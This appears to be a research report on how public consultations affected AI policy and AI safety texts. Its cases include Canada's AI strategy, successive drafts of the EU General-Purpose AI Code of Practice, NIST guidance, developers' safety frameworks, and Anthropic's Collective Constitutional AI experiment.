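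The government promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, but left open whether to put them in existing laws or a new one. It also promised a voluntary safety standard, work on labelling AI-generated material and an expert advisory group. Some submissions had asked for bans, for example on social scoring, but the government's main list of commitments included none.

The Australian government appears to have listened to the submissions but put off the hardest decision. It promised only to consider mandatory guardrails, and later dropped its plan for them. A researcher comparing the submissions with Australian policy would therefore find the government more responsive in January 2024 than two years later.

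Aaronson and Moreno do not count how many of the commenters' requests each government adopted, and they set no threshold for calling a government responsive. A government that refused a request may still have considered it. They also observe that fewer than 1% of each country's population replied, but that is true of almost any call for comment, including DSIT's, which still led to changes.

Much of what officials hear never appears in the written record. Nobody published a record of who attended the Australian events or what they said. The consultation on Britain's AI white paper, the UK Government's *AI regulation* (2023), drew 409 responses, and officials also spoke to 364 people in roundtables, workshops and meetings. Some roundtables were meant for groups that officials hear from less often. The government credited the responses with "a crucial role in building our understanding", but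 comparing texts cannot confirm or refute this.

### Canada's national AI strategy

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) spent a month asking the public what a new AI strategy should contain. Canada's proposed AI law had lapsed that January, according to the University of Georgia's *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*. ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) reports over 11,300 respondents and describes the consultation as the largest public one in the ministry's history. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* reports that 35% of respondents came from IT, technology or cybersecurity, so they were not a cross-section of the country.

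The ministry also appointed an expert task force and expected it to report within a month, but its reports did not appear until February 2026. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa called the timelines unrealistic and pointed out that the public got no extension.

The respondents gave about 64,600 answers to individual questions. ISED used several large language models to sort these into themes, with people checking the work at several stages. It said the system had classified at least 90% of responses correctly but didn't explain how it had measured this. In the resulting summary, ISED wrote, for example, that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting and keeping AI talent. It did not say who these respondents were or how many there were, as the news site BetaKit pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

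BetaKit's journalists then did their own count for *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, drawing up lists of keywords and searching all the submissions for them. Words about economic growth appeared in 35% of submissions, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided between AI's economic promise and its dangers.

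These figures show which topics people raised but not their views on them. BetaKit counted "privacy" as a sign of concern about harm, although a business owner complaining about privacy rules would use the same word. Respondents may also have repeated the ministry's language, since it had asked them about investment, Canadian "champions" and public trust. The strategy itself cites better evidence of a divided public, a survey in which 34% of Canadians thought AI was good for society and 36% thought it harmful.

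Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In his foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister for AI mentions the 11,000 submissions and writes that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". The strategy appears to match the submissions very well, but most of its six pillars also match the aims the ministry set for the consultation.

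| Aim of the consultation | Pillar of the strategy |
|---|---|
| Speed up safe adoption of AI | Powering AI adoption for shared prosperity |
| Scale Canadian AI champions and attract investment | Scaling Canadian champions |
| Strengthen sovereign infrastructure | Building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation |
| Build public trust, skills and safety | Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy; Empowering Canadians |
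| None | Building trusted partnerships and global alliances |

The ministry could have written these headings before it read the replies. A better test of whether the replies influenced the strategy is a subject that respondents raised without much prompting, such as the environment. The strategy says that Canada will link new data centres to clean energy and "robust environmental standards". But it mostly presents the country's clean electricity and cold climate as commercial advantages, and none of the key actions under the infrastructure pillar sets an environmental limit.

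Canada's national AI strategy partly matches the consultation input on regulation. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) lists risk-based regulation and liability laws among the main themes from the public and the task force. In the strategy, the government promises new privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification scheme for trustworthy products, but the key actions on protection include neither a general AI law nor a law on liability for AI.

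The strategy clearly reflects concern about harm, since protection is its first pillar. But it treats trust as important largely because people who trust AI will use it, and it aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Someone who told the ministry that AI should be used less would find their concern about harm in the strategy, but not their view that use should fall.

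### The EU's 2020 consultation and the AI Act

The European Commission consulted on a White Paper on AI in 2020, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) studied which kinds of views from the consultation lasted into the Act. Lake started with 440 position papers from the consultation and kept 326 after removing those in unsuitable languages or with too little content.

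He then wrote keyword rules that assigned sentences to themes such as innovation, fundamental rights or regulatory design, giving explicit demands more weight than descriptions. About 9% of sentences matched a rule. He used these to profile each organisation's priorities and sorted the organisations into six clusters. The clusters did not divide neatly into industry and civil society. The largest, whose members cared most about standards, certification and risk assessment, included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities.

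Finally, Lake applied the same rules to the White Paper and the Act and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each cluster's profile resembled each text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts cover the themes in the same proportions and 0 when they have no theme in common.

Between the White Paper and the Act, the technical governance cluster lost the least similarity, the innovation and industry interests clusters lost the most, and the rights cluster fell in between. Demands about rights lasted when they could take the form of prohibitions or human oversight duties, but broader statements about ethics and society faded. Innovation remained mainly in specific tools such as regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision.

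Lake calls this "institutional filtering". EU law must specify who has to do what and who will enforce it, so comments already written in those terms are easier to adopt. If he is right, the broad fears that individuals sent to NTIA would have little influence on policy even if officials read them all. DSIT's consultation also fits this explanation, since it corrected a legal term but left out ethics.

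However, almost any law covers duties and enforcement in more detail than the discussion paper that came before it. Lake acknowledges this difference in genre, but his comparison of proportions corrects only for the texts' different lengths. His method might have given much the same results for the Act even if nobody had submitted a position paper.

His keyword rules also measure how much attention a topic gets, not whether the texts agree about it. A company that wants lighter compliance duties and a campaigner who wants heavier ones both write about compliance. The large drop in similarity for industry doesn't show that it lost the argument, because it may have won valuable exceptions that take up only a few lines.

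Four years of negotiation also separate the White Paper from the final Act, the only two texts Lake coded. He says the pattern was already visible in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but he did not code it. The Act's rules on general-purpose models came after that proposal, partly in response to systems such as ChatGPT that did not exist when the consultation closed. Lake says the study cannot establish causes, but coding the 2021 proposal would at least show how much of the shift happened before Parliament and the member states began to amend it.

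### When a government gives up its preferred option

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, is easier to compare with what followed because the government stated its preferred option beforehand. That option would have let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, with strong opposition from the creative industries, and the government later said it no longer had a preferred option.

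The government's position moved in the direction that many respondents wanted, but it might have done so even if nobody had answered the consultation. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned publicly throughout, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to amend a data bill to force concessions on the subject.

### What a comparison of texts can establish

A match between a request and a policy is most informative when the government would otherwise have been unlikely to adopt the request. Let a be the chance that it adopts a change after people ask for it, and b the chance that it would have made the same change anyway. If asking never does harm, the probability that an adopted change is due to the request is

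(a − b)/a

Suppose a government already leans towards a policy and has an 80% chance of adopting it without comments, and comments raise that chance to 90%. If it adopts the policy, the probability that the comments made the difference is only 11%. If comments instead raise the chance of a change the government did not want from 10% to 40%, and it makes the change, that probability is 75%. These numbers are invented, and the real chances, with or without comments, cannot be found by comparing texts. But a government's earlier statements give some idea of what it would have done without comments.

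The White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. An executive order in January had already made American dominance in AI the goal and told officials to look for obstacles to remove. The plan, published in July, put deregulation near the top. Companies that had asked for lighter rules could cite the plan as evidence of their influence, but they would probably have got much of what they wanted without commenting. Canada's pillars are also weak evidence that consultation changed policy, because the ministry had already announced most of them as aims. The British government was less likely to have changed its copyright policy unprompted, though the public campaign may have done more than the consultation to change the outcome.

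Researchers could therefore learn more from requests that the government had opposed, or had apparently never thought of, than from the most common themes. A draft that officials published before they read the comments helps. If the draft omits a provision, officials were probably not planning to include it, and b is likely to be low.

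## Successive drafts compared: the EU Code of Practice, NIST guidance and developers' frameworks

A clause added or removed between two published drafts is one of the better signs that comments influenced the text. Changes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can be followed more closely than those to most AI safety texts, because the EU published three drafts before the final version, and in one of them the drafters explained which requests had prompted many of the changes.

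General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code turns these broad duties into specific ones. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

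### Who wrote the Code, and who could talk to them

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. These experts wrote every draft. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including developers, industry bodies, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing.

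The opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The draft of 14 November 2024 drew 354 and the draft of 19 December drew 336, according to the chairs' figures in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The survey form for the November draft, *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked people to rate and comment on each measure separately. The organisers wrote that the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible".

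Participants had two weeks to comment on the November draft, nearly four weeks over Christmas for the December draft, and 19 days for the draft of 11 March 2025. The chairs had only three weeks between the November deadline and the next draft. They warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might not have reached the clauses they left unchanged, so an unchanged clause in that draft is weak evidence that they had rejected the comments on it. They published nothing more for comment after the March draft, and the final text came out on 10 July, more than three months after the last deadline.

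Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round because, the Commission said, they were the Code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists it with the opening consultation as a basis for the text. The chairs announced extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models only with the March draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). If Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski are right that drafters are most open to alternatives before they publish anything, the developers' first workshop came when it could most influence the text.

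The table follows four provisions of the safety and security part, matched by subject because the numbering changed with every draft.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add new risk or the developer lacks expertise | A narrower duty, with a grace period | Required, with two exemptions |
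| Near misses | Must report | "Encouraged" to report | Among the data to track and report | Supporting data in reports of actual incidents |
| Smaller firms | Simplified compliance "where appropriate" | Separate performance indicators | Principle kept, indicators dropped | May ask the AI Office for support |

### The list of systemic risks

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The December draft's list was shorter, mainly because the chairs had merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". They also narrowed the manipulation risk, dropping the mention of misinformation, and noted that the discrimination risk did not cover lawful free expression.

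The December draft added a second list of "additional risks for consideration", such as privacy violations and damage to infrastructure. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, report strong criticism of this two-level scheme and say it treated large-scale discrimination as an optional risk. But discrimination was still on the mandatory list in December. The second list was also arguably an improvement, because under the November draft signatories "may identify" further risks, whereas the December draft required them to commit to considering the ones named.

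The March draft moved discrimination from the mandatory list to a group renamed "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven MEPs who had helped to negotiate the AI Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary".

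The chairs did not say who had asked for a shorter list, but one of the selection criteria they had published in December was that model developers must be able to assess the risk. Discrimination fits that criterion badly because it often depends on how somebody else uses a model, for example to screen job applicants. Companies made the same argument about other risks, but the chairs could have reached this view on their own.

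The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), keeps the four mandatory risks but also requires signatories to consider a wider set of possible harms, including harms to mental health and fundamental rights, and decide whether any is systemic for their model. Torchio and Goodger welcome this as the end of the two levels of risk. That seems too generous, because a company must always assess the four named risks but can conclude from its own analysis that the others don't apply. Still, on this point the last revision moved towards the Code's critics in Parliament and civil society.

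### Outside evaluation

The chairs explained their reasons most fully on outside evaluation. Developers had told them that qualified evaluators were scarce and that mandatory testing could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing before any release. Both sides asked who would count as a suitable evaluator.

The December draft was a compromise. A developer could do without outside evaluators if it had the expertise to do the assessment itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond those of models already on the EU market. It could also rely on its own tests if it searched in good faith for outside evaluators and found nobody. In return, the chairs defined what makes an evaluator qualified, including independence from the developer, and added protection from retaliation for evaluators who report their results.

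The chairs removed other hints of pre-approval at the same time. Under the November draft, a company's framework would have stated when its decisions "require authorisation from external actors". In the December draft, the chairs added that the Code required no such authorisation. They also specified that developers had to give the AI Office a model's safety report only when they put the model on the market, a change the chairs said they made because providers were worried.

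LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, describes the March version as narrower still, with a grace period until November 2025. The final text requires outside evaluation unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Torchio and Goodger suspect that companies will rarely use the "similarly safe" exemption, because they want to present each new model as different. But a company could easily advertise a model as more capable while arguing that it is no more dangerous.

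### Incidents and near misses

The November draft would have required developers to report "serious incidents and near-misses" to the AI Office. The December draft only "encouraged" them to report near misses. The chairs explained that the earlier draft had been inconsistent, because it mentioned near misses in a detailed measure but not in the general commitment above it. They said they had now "added" near misses as an encouraged action, so a reader who relied on their summary would not have learned that the change removed a duty.

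The chairs did not name any group that had asked for the change. They reported that respondents liked the commitment overall but wanted to know what counted as a serious incident. The AI Act may explain the rest of the change, because its reporting duty covers incidents that have happened but not near misses.

In December the chairs also told developers to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. They did not list breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which the Act also counts as serious incidents. The final text sets deadlines for reporting all of these, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for a breach of fundamental rights law. It still covers near misses, but only by requiring a company that reports an actual incident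 to include any related pattern of near misses it has noticed.

### Smaller firms

The November draft asked whether the measures on company governance should depend on a developer's size. In December the chairs proposed different performance indicators for large and small firms. A large company would appoint a chief risk officer with a properly staffed team, while a small one could make a single executive responsible for risk. The change looks like a direct result of the consultation, but it lasted only until March, when the chairs dropped all performance indicators from the Code.

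Only the general principle of simpler compliance for small firms remained, and the final text invites them to ask the AI Office for support. The chairs would have had to include this principle even if nobody had commented, because the AI Act calls for it. It also makes little difference to the safety part. The chairs assumed throughout that only a few companies would train models with systemic risk, and training one is so expensive that few of those companies will be small.

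### One company's requests

The EU drafts show what the chairs changed but rarely which company had asked for the change. A German lobbying register provides some of this information. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to Germany's economics ministry, including one on the December draft and one on the March draft.

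In the earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to its models. It also found some indicators too prescriptive, such as a fixed percentage of engineering hours, and asked the chairs to streamline the indicators. A month later, the chairs removed all the indicators, saying that they had instead "sharpened" the commitments on reporting.

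The later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, can be checked against the final text.

| Microsoft's request, April 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Refused. It is required unless an exemption applies |
| Move "harmful manipulation" off the mandatory list | Refused. It is one of the four mandatory risks |
| Drop near misses | Mostly refused. Related near misses belong in incident reports |
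| Drop the early assessment of whether the company's framework is adequate for each new model | Granted |

Microsoft's successful request concerned adequacy assessments. The November draft required a yearly check of whether each company's framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. In December, the chairs changed this to every six months. By March, the draft also required developers to submit an assessment about four weeks after notifying the AI Office of a new model, which Microsoft said would often be before training had finished. Torchio and Goodger count adequacy assessments among the deletions from the final Code. The final text drops the separate commitment but keeps a yearly check in the measure on updating frameworks, which is roughly what the November draft required.

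By the reasoning used for government policies, this is fairly good evidence that comments mattered. The chairs had included some version of the assessment in three drafts and had twice made it more demanding, so they probably weren't planning to cut it back. Nobody can say how much Microsoft influenced the change, since other companies may have asked for the same thing. The Commission's broader effort to simplify EU regulation, underway by mid-2025, may also have contributed.

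The register also shows that companies can comment outside a formal consultation. Microsoft sent its later paper to the ministry on 8 April, nine days after the deadline for comments to the chairs. Member states discussed the Code with the chairs through the AI Board, so a national ministry was a useful second route to them. Microsoft may have made the same points in the official survey, but only the German register made them public.

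### The charge of capture

In April 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access to the drafting. According to Torchio and Goodger, its report cited meetings with the Commission and the separate workshops held for developers. Experts from the working groups also reported a marked loss of transparency from around the time of the March draft. Torchio and Goodger write that industry, "particularly foreign companies", opposed strict measures throughout. US government representatives also tried to influence the text.

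The drafts give this charge some support. When the chairs said in December who had requested a change, it was often the providers, and the change usually lightened a duty. For example, providers said that publishing full safety reports was too burdensome, and the chairs let them black out commercially sensitive information or publish a summary. "A variety of stakeholders" asked for stronger whistleblower protection and got it in December. By July, the separate commitment on whistleblowers was gone, and a promise not to retaliate against staff remained only as one of the signs of a healthy company culture.

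The chairs defended the process by pointing out that the AI Office had chosen them for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests in the outcome, and said they had looked for compromises between providers and civil society. They again described themselves as independent experts in a closing statement published by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission argued that the companies bound by the Code needed to discuss it in detail, and said the AI Office was making those discussions transparent. These are reasonable grounds for holding developer workshops, but they don't explain why civil society had to wait until the last round for its own.

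Industry groups had mixed reactions to the Code, which suggests they did not think they had won. Twelve European digital associations called the March draft "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. After the final text came out, the software lobby BSA (2025) praised its protection of trade secrets and its closer fit with the AI Act. The German association Bitkom (2025) found it simpler than the early drafts but still too bureaucratic. Lobbyists have reason to keep complaining even when they are pleased, so their complaints are weaker evidence than the refusals in Microsoft's table.

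The companies had much of their influence because the Code was voluntary. In the terms of the agenda-setter model, the chairs were the proposer and each developer had a veto over its own signature. A developer that refused to sign would have to prove its compliance with the Act by itself. If following the Code was more trouble than that, nobody would sign, so the chairs had to consider what developers would accept even if they didn't care about the developers' profits.

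The Commission also made signing more attractive without weakening the Code's text any further. Torchio and Goodger report that after publication it announced a one-year grace period for signatories and a more lenient approach to proceedings and fines against them. This leniency may weaken enforcement.

The evidence for unequal access is therefore better than the evidence for capture. Developers met the drafters earlier and more often than anyone else, and most of the changes traceable to them made the Code less demanding. Some of these changes may also have improved it, for example by removing an assessment of models whose training was not finished. Torchio and Goodger call the final Code "an acceptable compromise", even though they thank the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, for contributing to their brief. Scoring each draft on Stelling and colleagues' criteria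 would be a fairer test than counting concessions.

### Who signed, and what has happened since

The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code adequate in August 2025. More than 20 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

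Developers had been making the same objection as Meta since the November draft, and the chairs had responded several times by cutting text back to the wording of the Act. These concessions did not satisfy Meta. They may have persuaded the other large American developers to sign, or those developers might have signed even the March draft to stay on good terms with the regulator.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Torchio and Goodger expect the first review of the Code by 2027. They want it to restore the whistleblower commitment and require developers to send the AI Office interim reports before releasing a model. Either change would reverse a decision the chairs made during the consultation.

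### NIST's drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance on AI and usually publishes the comments in full, so anyone can see who asked for what. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists 90 sets of comments on its general guide to managing AI risks. NIST (2024) lists about 80 on a companion guide to generative AI. These came from developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, AI safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research, civil rights organisations, music publishers, defence contractors and 14 US states.

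NIST's guidance on misuse, known as AI 800-1, is closer to a safety framework. It advises developers on how to keep people from using powerful models to build weapons or carry out cyber attacks. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. It had received more than 70 comments and listed the main changes it had made in response:

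- an appendix on how to evaluate models for misuse risk
- more specific advice on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons
- more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools
- advice on applying the guidance to open models
- recommendations for other companies in the supply chain, such as those that host models

The changes on marginal risk and open models are related. If people can already find dangerous information with a search engine, an open model that repeats it adds little risk, and its developer has less reason to withhold the model. Supporters of open models had made this argument for some time, and they appear to have succeeded here.

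NIST may instead have adopted the idea of marginal risk to agree with NTIA, another agency in the Department of Commerce. Within days of NIST's first draft, NTIA published a report on open models that relied heavily on the idea. NTIA had itself consulted the public, so comments could still have influenced NIST's revised draft through that consultation.

NIST's list of changes is more useful than the bare thanks that many governments give their respondents, but the EU chairs did better in December 2024 by describing the disagreement between developers and other participants over outside evaluation and how they had tried to settle it. NIST didn't say who had objected to the old text, so a reader has to go through the comments to find out.

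### Developers' own frameworks

Companies have occasionally labelled their safety frameworks as drafts. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a "beta" in December 2023 and called it a living document. xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months. Neither company ran a consultation like the EU's, which had a questionnaire, a deadline and a published response. By using these labels, the companies mainly indicated that they expected to change the documents.

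OpenAI and xAI both changed their texts. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its four levels of risk with two and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies. xAI missed its own deadline and published a full framework in August 2025. Neither company published outside comments with its revision or explained which changes came from them. OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but that document is separate from its safety framework.

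Many people criticised xAI's draft for being so brief, and the August version was more specific. The criticism might have contributed to this, but xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which requires signatories to have a framework. That would have been reason enough to finish one.

In the same month that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Microsoft asked the chairs of the EU Code to take manipulation, a closely related risk, off the list of mandatory risks. The chairs had to weigh that request against the views of hundreds of others, including MEPs who thought the list was already too short, and they refused it. OpenAI could make its change without asking anyone. Its reasons may have been good, since persuasion is hard to measure, but nobody outside the company had a chance to dispute them before the decision took effect.

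The Code doesn't add a consultation stage to company frameworks, and the public isn't given a draft. In the December draft of the Code, signatories had to give the AI Office the full text of an updated framework within five business days of confirming the update, and the final text has much the same requirement. The AI Office can object after it receives the framework.

A company could also show a draft privately to a few specialists. This might improve the text as much as a public call for comments would, or more, because the reviewers can see confidential security details. But it gives outsiders much weaker evidence, because they cannot tell what the reviewers said or whether the company took their advice. To get both benefits, the company could publish the reviewers' main criticisms with its replies, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

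### A bill shown only to legislators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave members of the US Congress a complete draft of a federal AI safety bill. The company did not publish the draft, and the public learned of it through Politico. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, calls it "an early, private draft" and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

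The bill would require developers to test their models for severe risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The rules would apply only to the largest companies. The policy paper behind the bill limits them to developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

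Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

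Anthropic's defence is that the ideas were already public. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a story The Business Times ran as *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that the bill turned the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework into legal text, and that the company had been advocating the framework to federal and state lawmakers since June. The company declined to say how widely it had shown the bill or how legislators had reacted. It could fairly add that interest groups often draft bills, that Congress would debate any bill before passing it, and that this one would impose new duties on Anthropic itself.

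The terms of Anthropic's bill do not obviously suggest a company trying to escape regulation. The bill would require regular outside reviews, whereas developers in the EU process fought strict requirements for outside evaluation. President Trump's administration had rejected calls for more oversight, so a bill with any power to block a model went further than the government then wanted.

The case against keeping the draft bill private is that the June policy paper left details open. A reader of the paper could support national rules in general and still object to the $1 billion threshold, to the exclusion of every agency but one, or to the particular state laws that the bill would override. The last objection matters most if the fallback is strong state regulation. People could not raise such objections while only legislators had the text. California's 2025 report on frontier AI, by contrast,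 was open for comment as a draft before it was finished.

Privacy also makes the bill's influence hard to study. If Congress eventually passes a law with the same 72-hour deadline, a researcher trying to trace the deadline to the bill would need to know which legislators had seen Anthropic's text, when they saw it, and whether it had changed after they replied. With the EU Code, a researcher could look for the deadline in earlier drafts and in the comments on them.

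## Experiments and deliberative panels

Experiments can produce two texts, or two groups of people, that differ mainly in whether the public had a say. Drafts and comments don't provide this comparison. Some of the best-documented cases come from AI companies, because retraining a small model on different rules is far easier than testing a different law in a country.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

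In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write the rules for a chatbot. The researchers used Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns to give answers like the ones picked. Anthropic's employees had already written a constitution for the company's model Claude, so the researchers could compare the new constitution with one written without public input.

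For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match by race. On the Polis platform, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after casting 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

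The sample was less representative than its quotas suggest. In pilots, many people had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The researchers therefore admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's own account of the project. Huang and colleagues assumed this screening would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. But far fewer people may have discussed generative AI with friends or family than had heard of ChatGPT, so the screening probably excluded more of the population than that figure implies.

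### How statements became rules

The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicated, hateful, meaningless or technically impossible, which left 275. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a chatbot's constitution can't give it the means to report anything.

Polis divided the participants into two groups. The researchers then scored each statement s by "group-aware consensus", or GAC, which for two groups is

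GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. In the raw data, the groups had 708 and 386 members. If 99% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 82% of all participants would agree with it, but it would score only 0.50. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, so this statement would be left out.

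*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority that is spread across both groups. A statement that 14% of each group rejected would score 0.74 and become a rule for everyone.

The researchers based the cut-off on the size of Anthropic's own constitution, not on a theory of how much consensus is enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they worried that training might fail on a text of a very different length. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic disclosed these decisions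 and said it was unsure whether it should have removed duplicates, because keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better.

Selecting for consensus also removed most of the difficult questions. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the constitution includes neither view. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "as smart as possible" or is "least scary". Almost anyone can agree with these because they rule out so little. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

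### What public input changed

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, and the two shared roughly half of their concepts. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Compared with Anthropic's principles, the public's more often described what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

Anthropic's text also gives more attention to catastrophic risk than the public's. The last 15 of its 58 principles concern threats to humanity, human control, and AI systems that want power, survival or an identity of their own. Only a handful of the public's 75 principles do, such as choosing the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The gap is partly due to editing, because the researchers merged duplicates in the public text while Anthropic's text contains repetition. But members of the public may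 also have thought less about these dangers than people who work on them. A developer that replaced its own text with the public's might therefore gain acceptance but lose some protection against catastrophic risk.

To see whether the differences affected behaviour, the researchers trained two small models with the same data, settings and random seeds, changing only the constitution.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
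|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by users (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ test) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

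Public input did not make the model less capable, and it seems to have reduced bias, particularly about disability. In October 2023, Anthropic called the reduction "clear but small". In a policy memo two months later, Anthropic (2023) wrote that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences" to a model's behaviour, but did not mention that the measured difference was small.

Users also compared how harmless the models were, and gave Anthropic's version a score 22 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. However, the paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model did better.

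Rules from the public made the model's answers to questions about political opinions less like the public's. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the principles on impartiality. It was more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. For example, it explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model refused. People may want a chatbot to state facts and stay out of politics even if they have strong political views.

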